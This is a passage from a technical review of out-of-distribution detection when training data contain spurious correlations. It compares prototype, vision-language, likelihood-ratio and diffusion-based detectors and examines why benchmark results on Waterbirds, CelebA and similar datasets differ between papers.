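1. Rescale every training representation to length 1, and average the rescaled vectors zᵢ of each class c to get its first prototype, p_c = (1/N_c) Σ zᵢ.
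2. Classify each training example by its nearest prototype. Replace the prototype of class c with the average of its correctly classified examples, and add a separate average for the examples mistaken for each other class. With C classes, a class can end up with as many as C prototypes.
3. Reassign each example to the nearest prototype of its own class, then recompute every prototype as the average of the examples assigned to it.

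The score of a new input is its distance to the nearest prototype of any class, with a minus sign:

S(x) = −minⱼ ‖z(x) − pⱼ‖

The third stage is needed because the first prototypes classify some minority birds correctly, and those birds would otherwise still be averaged with the majority birds.

A made-up example with two features shows what the extra prototypes do. The object feature is +1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird and 0 for a boat. The background feature is +2 for water and −2 for land. At ρ = 0.9, the average waterbird is at (1, 1.6) and the average landbird at (−1, −1.6). A waterbird on land, at (1, −2), is closer to the landbird average, so SPROD gives such birds their own prototype. The table shows the distance to the nearest prototype, without the rescaling to length 1.

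| | One prototype per class | After all three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Majority bird (waterbird on water) | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Minority bird (waterbird on land) | 2.04 | 0.00 |
| Shared-nuisance outlier (boat on water) | 1.08 | 1.00 |

With one prototype per class, the boat looks more familiar than the minority bird, and the AUROC on a balanced test set is 50%. Refinement raises it to 100%. Zohrabi and colleagues expect the extra prototypes to catch outliers that would otherwise pass because they share a background with a prototype, but in this example the boat ends up slightly closer to a prototype than before. Detection improves because the minority birds no longer score badly, which allows a stricter threshold.

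### When the mistakes do not reveal the nuisance

SPROD assumes that when a classifier mistakes an example of one class for another, the example shares a nuisance attribute with that other class. For instance, a waterbird classified as a landbird should have been photographed on land.

The assumption does not help if the background is too weak to cause mistakes. Suppose the background feature in the example is only +1 or −1. A waterbird on land is then 1.80 from the waterbird average and 2.01 from the landbird average, so SPROD classifies it correctly and adds no prototype for it. A boat on water is 1.02 from the waterbird average and still scores higher than the waterbird on land, so the AUROC stays at 50%. Real features vary from bird to bird, so a few minority birds will usually be misclassified. The third stage can then assign other minority birds to the prototype made from these.

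A classifier may also misclassify a landbird with a duck-like bill, or appear to make a mistake because the label is wrong. An average of such examples represents odd birds or labelling errors instead of a background, and the detector will treat any outlier near that average as in-distribution. Zohrabi and colleagues note that CelebA is known for noisy labels.

Another difficulty arises when a nuisance occurs with only one class, such as the feeders that often appear with hummingbirds in ImageNet. A hummingbird without a feeder need not resemble any other particular class, so there may be no consistent group of mistakes to average. Zohrabi and colleagues acknowledge that most of the misleading cues in their ImageNet test are of this type and suit their method less well.

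### Results on five benchmarks

Zohrabi and colleagues compared SPROD with 11 other detectors on a frozen ResNet-50, using the strongest correlation available in each dataset. The table gives AUROC / FPR95 percentages for shared-nuisance outliers, averaged over five runs.

| ID data | MSP | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | SPROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.3 / 87.9 | 90.2 / 49.2 | 98.6 / 4.8 | 98.8 / 4.7 |
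| CelebA | 46.0 / 98.7 | 57.8 / 96.0 | 54.5 / 94.4 | 61.6 / 93.7 |
| UrbanCars | 38.5 / 97.3 | 91.8 / 39.0 | 91.1 / 42.5 | 97.4 / 19.0 |
| Animals in eight settings | 79.7 / 83.8 | 62.9 / 93.0 | 79.7 / 79.9 | 82.1 / 70.1 |
| ImageNet classes with misleading cues | 83.1 / 74.1 | 58.4 / 90.5 | 77.4 / 70.4 | 85.3 / 58.0 |
| Average | 61.9 / 88.4 | 72.2 / 73.5 | 80.3 / 58.4 | 85.0 / 49.1 |

SPROD has the best AUROC on every dataset. It leads the nearest-neighbour score by 4.7 points on average, but its average lead over the best alternative for each dataset is smaller. The nearest-neighbour score is almost as good on Waterbirds. The relative Mahalanobis distance reaches 81.9% on the animals and the gradient-based detector GradNorm reaches 85.2% on ImageNet, both within 0.2 points of SPROD. SPROD is clearly better only on UrbanCars and CelebA. Its strength is that it does comparatively well on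 every dataset, whereas each of its rivals does poorly on at least one.

UrbanCars suits the method well because both of its misleading cues link city cars with country cars seen in a city. Mistakes on this dataset therefore probably reveal the nuisance.

CelebA is the opposite case. At the threshold that accepts 95% of the ID portraits, SPROD also accepts 93.7% of the bald men, and random scores would accept 95%. SPROD has the best result in the table but is still of no practical use at that threshold, probably because pretraining on general photographs rarely requires a network to represent hair colour. Regmi trained a network for the task and obtained an AUROC of 82.5% on CelebA with MSP alone. The two tests may differ in other ways, but a gap of more than 20 points suggests that frozen features are a poor starting point when the classes differ in a small detail.

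Also on CelebA, both SPROD and the nearest-neighbour score detected outliers better with a small number of training portraits than with the full training set. This result is harder to explain. Label noise might contribute, though a smaller random sample should contain about the same share of wrong labels.

Frozen features are sufficient to detect novel-nuisance outliers. When the outliers are house numbers and two sets of scenes, SPROD and the nearest-neighbour score both average about 100% AUROC across the five tasks, and the Mahalanobis score averages 99.4%. MSP averages 80.8% and is close to chance on UrbanCars, at 52.6%.

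### Why training on the task can hurt

On Waterbirds, Zohrabi and colleagues also fine-tuned the network, continuing to train its weights on the birds. This generally made shared-nuisance outliers harder to detect, with both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Fine-tuning hurt feature-based detectors more than output-based ones, while a stronger correlation hurt output-based detectors more.

One possible reason is that fine-tuning weakens features that respond to any bird. These features do not help separate the two classes, but they are the best evidence that an empty lake contains no bird. Zohrabi and colleagues do not test this explanation.

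The effect is large if results from different papers are comparable. SPROD reaches an AUROC of 98.28% and an FPR95 of 7.27% on Waterbirds with a frozen ResNet-18. For reweighting with the Mahalanobis score on the same architecture, Zohrabi and colleagues read a value below 90% from Zhang and Ranganath's plots. Training to remove the background may therefore have been repairing damage caused by fine-tuning.

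The finding may not carry over to other tasks. Pretraining data usually includes many birds and boats, but pretraining may never have required the network to distinguish healthy tissue from a rare lesion. The fine-tuning experiment used only Waterbirds, and the CelebA results suggest that some tasks need training.

SPROD's performance also depends on the pretrained network. Across ten networks, its average AUROC over the five benchmarks ranges from 83.0% with ResNet-18 to 90.1% with Swin-B, a type of vision transformer. Averaged over the networks as well as the benchmarks, AUROC is 86.1% for SPROD, 80.7% for the nearest-neighbour score, 76.9% for the Mahalanobis score and 66.1% for MSP. Plain class means, SPROD's first stage, are already competitive on Waterbirds at ρ = 0.5, and the later stages matter mainly at ρ = 0.9.

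### Distance against softmax

Zohrabi and colleagues also computed a confidence score from the same prototypes by applying softmax to the negative distances and taking the highest probability. The features and prototypes were identical, so any difference in performance must come from the scoring rule. The softmax score did much worse on the two-class tasks, but the drop was smaller on the animals and ImageNet classes.

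With two prototypes at distances d₁ and d₂, the softmax score is

1 / (1 + exp(−|d₁ − d₂|))

The softmax score depends only on the gap between the distances to the two prototypes. A duck that is 1 from the waterbird prototype and 2 from the landbird prototype scores 73%. An outlier at distances 6 and 7 also scores 73%, although it is far from everything in the training data. Another at distances 6 and 8 scores 88%. The plain distance score would flag both outliers.

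As with the relative Mahalanobis distance, less information is lost when there are many classes.

### Class names instead of training images

Vision-language models make it possible to build prototypes from words. CLIP, the best-known example, has an image encoder and a text encoder that produce vectors in a shared space. Training on 400 million image-caption pairs brings each image's vector close to that of its caption.

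Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, use this for detection without any task-specific training, which is why such methods are called *zero-shot*. Their maximum concept matching (MCM) score encodes a sentence such as "this is a photo of a waterbird" for each known class. If sₖ(x) is the cosine similarity between the image vector and the sentence for class k, the score is

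S(x) = maxₖ exp(sₖ(x)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ(x)/τ)

where τ is a temperature. With the names of 200 bird species as the known classes and scenes from Places as outliers, MCM reached an AUROC of 98.57% and an FPR95 of 6.65%.

MCM applies a softmax to CLIP's similarities, although the same step made detection much worse when applied to SPROD's distances. Ming, Cai and colleagues argue that CLIP is different because its highest similarity is often about the same for ID images and outliers. An outlier tends to be about equally similar to all the class names, while an ID image is clearly more similar to one of them, so the gaps between similarities help distinguish the two. They prove that, above a certain temperature, the softmax score accepts no more outliers than the raw similarity does. The proof assumes that an outlier's similarities, apart from the highest one, are nearly equal. An image of an empty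 lake could satisfy this assumption and still be much more similar to "waterbird" than to any other name, which would give it a high MCM score. The theorem only compares the two scores, so it does not guarantee that either will detect such an image.

*Concept Matching with Agent for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduced concept matching with agent (CMA), which restores some information about the overall level of similarity. CMA adds neutral sentences that describe no particular object, usually as many as there are classes. The softmax denominator includes these sentences, but the maximum is taken only over the real classes.

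In a made-up example, a duck has similarities of 0.30 and 0.26 to the two class names, and a boat on a lake has 0.25 and 0.21. Both have a gap of 0.04, so MCM gives them the same score, 98% at τ = 0.01. If we add two neutral sentences with a similarity of 0.24 to both images, the duck still scores 98%, but the boat drops to 57%. The method depends on neutral sentences attracting outliers more than they attract birds. Lee, Cao and colleagues observed this in CLIP and claim that CMA is robust to shared-nuisance outliers.

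For Waterbirds, Zohrabi and colleagues cite AUROCs of 98.36% for MCM and 98.62% for CMA, against 99.01% for SPROD with CLIP's image encoder. Their appendix instead gives 99.01% for CMA and attributes the 98.62% to a method that uses descriptions written by a language model. If the appendix is right, CMA and SPROD are tied. Other papers they cite report 90.31% and 93.30% for MCM on Waterbirds. This variation for a single method is much larger than the differences between methods, so the figures do not support a ranking.

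### Do vision-language models share the weakness?

A zero-shot detector never uses the Waterbirds training set, so a correlation in that set cannot affect it. Zohrabi and colleagues therefore regard zero-shot results as only a partial test of the problem. But CLIP learned from captioned images that have their own correlations. According to *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), associations between objects and backgrounds, such as sharks with water, are a dominant source of spurious correlations in models like CLIP. The paper also notes that low accuracy on unusual backgrounds can come from confusing similar classes as well as from relying on the background.

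More direct evidence about confidence scores comes from Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*. They tested three frozen models on Waterbirds: OpenAI's CLIP, a CLIP model trained on the public LAION collection, and SigLIP, which uses a different training loss. They computed logits for 200 species names and combined them into one logit for waterbirds and one for landbirds. With two classes, MSP ranks images exactly as the *margin* does, the gap between the two logits. The maximum logit also keeps their average:

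maximum logit = average of the two logits + half the margin

They set a threshold meant to accept 80% of the images and compared acceptance rates across the four combinations of bird and background. The table shows, in percentage points, how far the rate for the least accepted group fell below the overall rate.

| Model | Margin | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 13.3 | 4.2 |
| LAION CLIP | 22.0 | 4.0 |
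| SigLIP | 15.6 | 6.2 |

The margin was lower for birds on unusual backgrounds even among images that the model classified correctly. To check that the background was responsible, Sahoo and colleagues pasted the same birds, at the same position and size, onto different scenes. For the OpenAI model, a change between land and water moved the margin 1.67 times as much as a change to another scene of the same type. The ratio was 1.56 for the LAION model and 1.39 for SigLIP. The average of the two logits moved by nearly the same amount under both kinds of change.

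The experiment uses known birds rather than outliers, so it covers only half of the detection problem. It shows that unusual backgrounds lower the confidence of ID images in frozen vision-language models. In the toy classifier, this drop in confidence alone lowered the threshold and made the detector accept more outliers. The other half is whether a familiar background raises the score of a boat, and testing that would require outliers that contain objects.

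Using the maximum logit is not a general solution. It raised the overall error rate among accepted Waterbirds images by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On NICO++, which shows 60 kinds of object in six contexts, it raised the error rate in the worst context by 5.4 to 6.6 points. For OpenAI's CLIP on NICO++, adding random noise to the margin gave a better trade-off between even acceptance and accuracy.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2026) modifies MCM for inputs from a changed environment by adding a second softmax term, weighted by how well the two environments align.

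### Likelihood ratios

Another family of methods models the images without class labels and tries to subtract the contribution of the background. The simplest such detector fits a density model p(x) to the training data and flags inputs with a low likelihood, but this can fail badly. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a density model on Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothes on black backgrounds, and used handwritten digits as outliers. The digits had higher likelihoods than the clothes, and the AUROC was 8.9%.

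The model predicts each pixel from the pixels before it, and an image's log-likelihood is the sum of the log-likelihoods of its pixels. Black pixels are easy to predict, and images of digits have more of them. Across images, the log-likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of black pixels.

To remove this influence, Ren, Liu and colleagues treat an input as a background part x_B and a semantic part x_S that are independent of each other:

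p(x) = p(x_B) · p(x_S)

They then train a second model, p₀, on copies of the training data in which they have replaced a random share of the pixels, usually 10–20%, with other values. The noise damages the shapes of the clothes but leaves most of the black background intact. The score is the log-likelihood ratio

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x) ≈ log p(x_S) − log p₀(x_S)

The background terms cancel if both models describe the background equally well. The remaining value is high when the first model predicts the object much better than the second does.

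Suppose, with made-up numbers, that both models give each black pixel a log-likelihood of −0.1. The first model gives each pixel of a shirt −3, and the second gives it −4 because the second has seen only damaged shirts. Neither model has seen digits, so both give each pixel of a pen stroke −3.

| | Shirt (ID) | Digit (outlier) |
|---|---|---|
| Black pixels | 384 | 634 |
| Object pixels | 400 | 150 |
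| log p(x) | −1,238 | −513 |
| log p₀(x) | −1,638 | −513 |
| Likelihood ratio | 400 | 0 |

The digit has a higher likelihood than the shirt but a lower likelihood ratio. The measured ratios had the same pattern, with digits close to zero and clothes mostly above zero. The table gives the resulting AUROCs in per cent.

| Known data | Outliers | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST digits | 8.9 | 99.4 |
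| CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 9.5 | 93.0 |
| Bacterial DNA, 10 classes known before 2011 | 60 classes discovered after 2016 | 62.6 | 75.5 |

The DNA test is the most realistic of these. Its main nuisance is the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which varies widely among bacteria and strongly affects the likelihood. New classes of bacteria can have the same share as known ones, which makes them shared-nuisance outliers. The ratio had the highest AUROC of the methods compared, at 75.5%, followed by ODIN at 69.7% and an ensemble of 20 classifiers at 69.5%. It still made many errors.

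The method depends on noise that destroys the object and preserves the background. This is easy when the background is black. In a bird photograph, the same noise could damage the texture of leaves as much as that of feathers, and the forest would then contribute to the ratio. The method also needs the right amount of noise, which Ren, Liu and colleagues chose using outliers from a different source, such as pictures of letters for the Fashion-MNIST test. They propose using simulated outliers when no real ones are available.

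A spurious correlation violates the assumption that object and background are independent, but this may do little damage. At ρ = 0.9, with balanced classes and backgrounds, the correlation changes a waterbird's log-likelihood by 2.20, which equals the background weight in the toy classifier. A weight of that size ruined detection in the toy classifier, but the same change matters much less here because the log-likelihood of a whole image can be in the hundreds or thousands. The main problem for density models is the amount of background in an image, whether or not the background predicts the class.

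### Projection Regret

*Projection Regret* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the background by comparing images instead of likelihoods. It adds a moderate amount of noise to an image x, then removes the noise with a diffusion model trained on the ID images to get a *projection* Π(x). This tends to turn an unfamiliar object into a familiar one while leaving the background much the same. Too little noise changes nothing, and too much makes the model produce an unrelated image.

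The distance between an image and its projection should therefore be large for outliers. Choi and colleagues use a perceptual distance d, which compares images by the features of a neural network instead of pixel by pixel. But the background can still dominate this distance. In their example, the model was trained on churches and the outlier is a bridge. The projection turns the bridge into a church, but the bridge covers only a small part of the picture, so the distance is smaller than for a real church, whose background changes slightly during projection.

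Their solution is to project twice. The first projection, x′ = Π_α(x), should be a familiar object on nearly the same background. Projecting x′ again measures how much the background alone changes. The score, which is high for outliers, is

PR(x) = E[d(x, Π_β(x))] − E[d(x′, Π_β(x′))]

where α and β are noise levels and E is an average over random noise. Suppose the bridge is 0.20 from its projection, and its church-like version x′ is 0.08 from the next one. The regret is 0.12. A church with a busy background might have distances of 0.25 and 0.24, which leaves only 0.01. The first distance alone would have ranked the church as the more unusual image.

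The table shows AUROC in per cent with CIFAR-10 as the known data. LMD is an earlier diffusion method that hides parts of an image and measures how well the model fills them in.

| Outliers | LMD | Distance to projection | With subtraction | With several noise levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 97.9 | 96.6 | 98.6 | 99.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.0 | 66.7 | 76.0 | 77.5 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 73.4 | 76.2 | 82.8 | 83.7 |
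| ImageNet | 68.6 | 71.8 | 79.5 | 81.4 |

The subtraction adds 2 points for house numbers and 7 to 9 points for the other sets, whose backgrounds are more like those of CIFAR-10. This pattern would be expected if the subtraction removes a background effect. The scores themselves are less impressive. Wang and colleagues obtained 87.9% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 using MSP from an ordinary classifier trained with class labels. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as outliers, Projection Regret reached only 57.7%.

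The coloured MNIST task of Ming, Yin and Li, at its strongest correlation, is a cleaner test of shared nuisances. Projection Regret accepted 4.2% of the unfamiliar digits in familiar colours, with an AUROC of 99.0%. In Ming, Yin and Li's experiments, the energy score accepted far more. The Gram-matrix score accepted about as many as Projection Regret, but it needs a classifier trained with labels, while Projection Regret uses none.

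All of these images are only 32 pixels wide. Choi and colleagues expect more difficulty at high resolution, where the fast type of diffusion model they use produces poorer images. The method is also much slower than other reconstruction methods because each score requires many projections. Photographs without an object, like the Waterbirds outliers, would also be hard to detect. The model would have to add a bird to an empty lake for the first distance to be large, and if it returned the lake unchanged, the regret would be close to zero.

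## Why results differ between test sets and papers

Published results for the same detector on the same dataset can differ by more than 15 points. On Waterbirds, results differ on whether the Mahalanobis score beats maximum softmax probability (MSP). The table gives AUROC in per cent for shared-nuisance outliers and lists the main settings.

| | Ming and colleagues | Regmi | Zohrabi and colleagues |
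|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.2 | 77.2 | 62.3 |
| Mahalanobis score | 82.7 | 73.8 | 90.2 |
| Correlation strength ρ | 0.7 | about 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Network | ResNet-18, fine-tuned | ResNet-18, fine-tuned | ResNet-50, frozen |
| Layers in the Mahalanobis score | All | One | One |

### Correlation, layers and fine-tuning

Correlation strength probably explains little of this difference. With the energy score, Ming and colleagues measured an AUROC of 80.98% at ρ = 0.7 and 79.81% at ρ = 0.9, a drop of 1.2 points. A similar drop in MSP would account for a little over half of the two-point gap between the first two MSP results in the table. Regmi obtained 77.66% with the energy score, which is well within the run-to-run spread of Ming and colleagues' result at ρ = 0.9.

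The choice of layers matters more for the Mahalanobis score. When Regmi combined several layers instead of using a single one, AUROC on Waterbirds rose from 73.8% to 84.7% and FPR95 fell from 93.6% to 62.2%. The higher AUROC is close to the 82.7% of Ming and colleagues, who also combined layers, so the choice of layers can explain why the score beats MSP in one paper and loses to it in the other.

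The same explanation fails on CelebA. Both papers fine-tune a ResNet-18 to separate grey hair from other hair at a correlation of about 0.8, and both use bald men as outliers. The Mahalanobis score reached 83.1% for Ming and colleagues, but only 59.4% for Regmi with one layer and 56.4% with several. MSP was instead lower for Ming and colleagues, at 68.2% against Regmi's 82.5%, while the energy scores agree almost exactly, at 82.0% and 82.5%. Training details may be responsible, as Ming and colleagues searched over several learning rates and weight penalties, while Regmi started from a fixed learning rate of 0.01. Neither paper measures how these choices affect detection.

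Freezing the network is the most likely reason for the Mahalanobis score's 90.2% in the last column. Zohrabi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Waterbirds hurt feature-based detectors most, and that using a ResNet-18 instead of a ResNet-50 made little difference. But fine-tuning generally hurt output-based detectors too, so freezing should have raised the MSP result, which is the lowest of the three. Perhaps the frozen features separate the two kinds of bird less clearly, so more birds get low-confidence outputs, but this hasn't been tested.

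Despite these differences, Regmi and Zohrabi and colleagues rank most detectors similarly. For the ten detectors that appear in both papers, the rank correlation between Waterbirds AUROCs is 0.61. The Mahalanobis score, which depends most on fine-tuning, ranks eighth in Regmi's results and first in Zohrabi and colleagues'. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.93. Apart from this exception, a detector's rank therefore seems to carry over between papers better than its AUROC does.

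### The mix of images in the test set

AUROC is an average over the groups of ID inputs. If a share w of the test birds belongs to the majority groups, then

AUROC = w · AUROC(majority) + (1 − w) · AUROC(minority)

Zhang and Ranganath give the training and validation sets the same correlation but balance the test set, so w is 0.5. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 90% for majority birds and 65% for minority birds. Its overall AUROC is 77.5% on a balanced test set and 87.5% on one with ρ = 0.9.

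Going from the first kind of test set to the second raises the AUROC by 0.4 times the gap between the groups. Composition could plausibly contribute to the 15-point difference between the MSP results of Regmi and those of Zohrabi and colleagues, but to explain all of it, the gap would have to be very large, about 37 points.

Classification accuracy is weak evidence of which test sets contain more majority birds. At ρ = 0.9, models given ordinary training reached 94.7% accuracy in Ming and colleagues' tests, 93.7% in Regmi's, and 89.4% on Zhang and Ranganath's balanced test set. Either more majority birds or better training could explain the higher accuracies.

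The result would also depend on how many water scenes and how many land scenes the outlier set contains. In Zohrabi and colleagues' training set, one class of bird has 3.3 times as many examples as the other. A classifier that learns this ratio adds ln 3.3, or 1.20, to the larger class's log-odds. In the toy classifier at ρ = 0.9, an outlier on that class's usual background then scores 2.20 + 1.20 = 3.40, while an outlier on the other background scores 1.00.

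Results can differ widely even for zero-shot detection, which involves no training on the dataset. Zohrabi and colleagues collected three published results for maximum concept matching (MCM) on Waterbirds, all with the same size of CLIP network, and FPR95 ranges from 5.9% to 25.7%. Fine-tuning and training correlation cannot explain these differences, so they must come from the test images, the class names and prompts, or the settings of the score.

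### The seed that generates the images

Papers that test on Waterbirds may use different versions of the dataset. To change the correlation strength, researchers run a script that pairs birds with backgrounds at random, and the random seed determines which bird appears on which background. When Zhang and Ranganath noticed that their baseline results were far from those of Ming and colleagues, they tried other seeds to try to reproduce the earlier numbers. They found that the baseline results were "drastically different" from seed to seed.

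Their own methods generally also improved results on three additional versions of the dataset, so the evidence that these methods help is stronger than the evidence for how much they help.

One reason for the sensitivity to the seed may be that few training images pair a bird with its unusual background. At ρ = 0.9, only 480 of the 4,795 images in Zohrabi and colleagues' training set do. These 480 images are the main evidence in training that the background is unreliable, and a new seed chooses different birds and scenes for them.

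Error bars often omit this source of variation. Zohrabi and colleagues ran every experiment five times and report a standard deviation of 0.0 for the nearest-neighbour score on Waterbirds. That score is deterministic when the features are frozen, so the images were probably the same in every run. Their MSP result has a standard deviation of 0.6 points and Regmi's has 0.7, but the two results are 15 points apart. These standard deviations measure how repeatable an experiment is on one version of the dataset.

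The seed also complicates studies of correlation strength. If each value of ρ has its own generated dataset, a difference in results between ρ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.9 reflects both the change in correlation and random variation between the datasets. Generating several datasets for each value would separate the two effects.

### Are the outliers really outliers?

A shared-nuisance outlier by definition contains an object from a new class, but the Waterbirds outliers are scenes without any object of interest. Regmi makes this explicit by setting the semantic part of the outlier to the empty set. A detector that succeeds on this test may not succeed on scenes that contain a new object, such as a boat.

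The classifier still should not label an empty scene. A lakeside camera produces this kind of outlier when reeds moving in the wind trigger it. The test is therefore useful, but it is narrower than the boat example suggests.

The ID and outlier test images also differ in how they were made. Every ID image has a bird pasted onto a scene, whereas the outliers are ordinary photographs from Places. A detector that responds to cut edges or mismatched lighting could tell the two apart without recognising birds. This might partly explain why the nearest-neighbour score reaches 98.6% AUROC with frozen features.

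Coloured MNIST fits the definition better because its outliers are unfamiliar digits that share a nuisance attribute, colour, with the training data. However, the task is very artificial.

In CelebA, whether a bald man is an outlier depends partly on how the classes are defined. They are "blond" and "not blond" for Zhang and Ranganath and for Zohrabi and colleagues, and "grey" and "not grey" for Ming and colleagues and for Regmi. If "not blond" means everyone without blond hair, a bald man belongs to that class, and a confident "not blond" is the right answer. He is an outlier only if both classes are limited to people with hair. Even then, the training portraits labelled "not blond" must exclude bald men, or the network will have learned that they belong there.

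This ambiguity may help explain the very low scores on the blond task. With frozen features, Zohrabi and colleagues report an AUROC of 46.0% for MSP, which means bald men tend to get slightly more confident outputs than ordinary portraits. Being male pushes the network towards "not blond", because most men in the training set are in that class, but so does having no blond hair. The test therefore cannot separate the misleading cue of gender from the correct inference that a bald man is not blond.

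This objection applies less to the grey-hair task. Ming and colleagues' classifier labelled 86.5% of bald men as grey-haired, which is wrong whether baldness counts as "not grey" or as a new class. However, "grey" might be a fair label for men who are bald on top and grey at the sides.

Label noise in CelebA adds to the difficulty, and Zohrabi and colleagues do not estimate how much there is. Suppose 10% of the portraits marked "bald" show people with ordinary hair. These are ID inputs, so a perfect detector would accept 95% of them at the usual threshold. Its measured FPR95 would be 9.5% instead of zero, and its AUROC 95% instead of 100%. This much noise would hide the difference between good detectors, but it could not produce an AUROC near 50%.

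### UrbanCars and its two nuisances

Zohrabi and colleagues added three test sets to address some of these limitations. The first, UrbanCars, consists of composite images that show a city or country car from the Stanford Cars dataset on a background from Places, with a second object to the right of the car. They generated a version in which the background and the second object match the class with a correlation of 95%.

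Two classes, two backgrounds and two types of object give eight groups. Most training images come from the groups in which class, background and object all match, including 3,606 images of country cars in country scenes beside country objects. If background and object were independent within a class of 4,000 cars, about 3,610 cars would have both the usual background and the usual object, and only 10 would have neither.

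The outliers come in two versions, scenes alone and scenes with the second object but no car. The main results use the second version, which is harder. Because these outliers also contain a pasted object, they avoid one weakness of Waterbirds. The nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores still had AUROCs above 91%, so these detectors do not succeed only by detecting that an image contains a pasted object.

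MSP reached only 38.5%, far below chance. Extending the toy classifier to two misleading cues shows how this can happen. At a correlation of 95%, each cue has a weight of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, while the car itself keeps a weight of 2.

| Input | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| City car, both cues urban | 2 + 2.94 + 2.94 | 7.89 |
| City car, one cue urban and one rural | 2 + 2.94 − 2.94 | 2.00 |
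| City car, both cues rural | 2 − 2.94 − 2.94, sign ignored | 3.89 |
| Outlier, urban scene and urban object | 2.94 + 2.94 | 5.89 |
| Outlier, urban scene only | 2.94 | 2.94 |

If all eight groups are equally common in the test set, half the cars have cues that conflict with each other, and a quarter have two cues that both point to the wrong class. An outlier with two urban cues scores higher than all of these cars, so the AUROC is 25%. An outlier with only the scene cue scores higher than half the cars, so the AUROC is 50%. With a single misleading cue, the toy model's AUROC could not fall below 50% on a balanced test set. The toy model is also consistent with the finding that scenes without the second object are easier to detect.

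### Animals MetaCoCo and Spurious ImageNet

Animals MetaCoCo uses real photographs instead of composites and covers 26 kinds of animal in eight settings. Zohrabi and colleagues selected the photographs from MetaCoCo, a larger collection, then corrected labels and removed duplicates and irrelevant images. They hold out two kinds at a time, leaving the other 24 as the known classes.

These photographs, unlike the Waterbirds outliers, contain a new object in a familiar setting. The correlations are weaker than in the two-class datasets and vary between animals, and some animals appear in many more photographs than others. This is closer to a typical collection of real photographs.

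FPR95 also varies widely between runs on this test. SPROD averages 70.1% with a standard deviation of 12.0 points, and the nearest-neighbour score averages 79.9% with a standard deviation of 10.9 points. If the five runs are independent, the difference between the two methods is only about 1.4 standard errors. The AUROCs vary much less, by about half a point.

Spurious ImageNet consists of real photographs that show a misleading cue without the object that usually accompanies it. As Zohrabi and colleagues describe it, the images come from OpenImages and Flickr, and classifiers consistently assign them to particular ImageNet classes. The known data are the 100 classes affected. There are two types of cue:

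- A cue can be enough to produce a class on its own, as when a bird feeder is classified as a hummingbird.
- A cue can occur with two classes but favour one of them. A jet of water may be classified as a fireboat, although it could equally belong to a fountain.

The collection shows that such cues occur in ordinary training data without anyone planting them. Its images were selected because they fool classifiers, so error rates on them do not indicate how often such outliers occur.

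On this test, a frozen ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet in the usual way has already learned the 100 classes, along with their misleading cues. But on Waterbirds, the frozen features have never been trained on the correlation between birds and scenery.

### What changes with more classes

In Zohrabi and colleagues' results, the Mahalanobis score leads MSP by 12 to 53 points on the three two-class tasks but trails it by 17 points on the 24 animals and by 25 points on the 100 ImageNet classes. They also observe that the advantage of feature-based detectors seems to shrink on larger datasets with many classes.

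One likely reason is that a background shared by several classes cannot make the classifier confident in any one of them. Suppose 24 animal classes are split evenly among eight backgrounds, so three are associated with snow. Snow adds 2.20 to the logits of those three classes, a recognisable animal adds 5 to the logit of its own class, and all other logits are 0. The softmax then gives these confidence values.

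| Input | MSP |
|---|---|
| Known animal on its usual background | 97% |
| Known animal on an unusual background | 76% |
| Unknown animal on snow | 19% |

With two classes, the same background weight of 2.20 would give an outlier 90% confidence. Here, the three snow animals split the probability, and the outlier scores well below every known animal.

A bird feeder is different because it points to a single class, but the cue still has to outweigh many alternatives. With 100 classes and all other logits at 0, a cue must add 6.79 to one logit to produce 90% confidence, compared with 2.20 for two classes. This may be why MSP reaches 83.1% on Spurious ImageNet even though the images were chosen because classifiers get them wrong.

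Distances can also become less informative with more classes, because the detector accepts an input that is close to any known class, and an unfamiliar animal is more likely to be close to at least one of them. Besides the number of classes, the type of outlier also changes between these tests, from an empty scene to another animal.

Regmi's results do not show the same pattern. The table gives AUROC in per cent for networks trained or fine-tuned on each task. The outliers are shared-nuisance images in the first two rows, held-out aircraft and car models in the aircraft and car rows, and conventional outliers in the CIFAR rows.

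| Known data | Classes | MSP | Mahalanobis, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 | 77.2 | 73.8 |
| CelebA | 2 | 82.5 | 59.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 91.1 | 89.8 |
| Aircraft | 90 | 80.5 | 66.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 78.5 | 68.3 |
| Cars | 150 | 87.1 | 70.5 |

MSP is ahead everywhere, including on both two-class tasks, and its lead is largest on CelebA. The Mahalanobis score's large lead on two-class tasks therefore seems to require frozen features as well as few classes. A cleaner test would merge the 24 animals into two broad classes, keep the same photographs and network, and measure how the gap changes.

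### From benchmarks to applications

All the results compared in this section come from datasets that researchers assembled for experiments. The arguments for practical relevance rely on untested examples, such as Zhang and Ranganath's factory and Regmi's diagnostic model that accepts any medical image containing a familiar artefact.

Other experiments are closer to real applications but do not specifically measure detection of outliers that share nuisance attributes with the training data. The studies of skin lesions and chest X-rays used real medical images to measure how well a robust classifier recognised known conditions. Ren, Liu and colleagues' DNA test included newly discovered bacteria, but it did not evaluate shared-nuisance outliers separately from the others.

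To predict performance in a hospital or factory, one would need to know what share s of the real outliers has familiar nuisances. The overall miss rate is

s · FPR95(shared-nuisance) + (1 − s) · FPR95(novel-nuisance)

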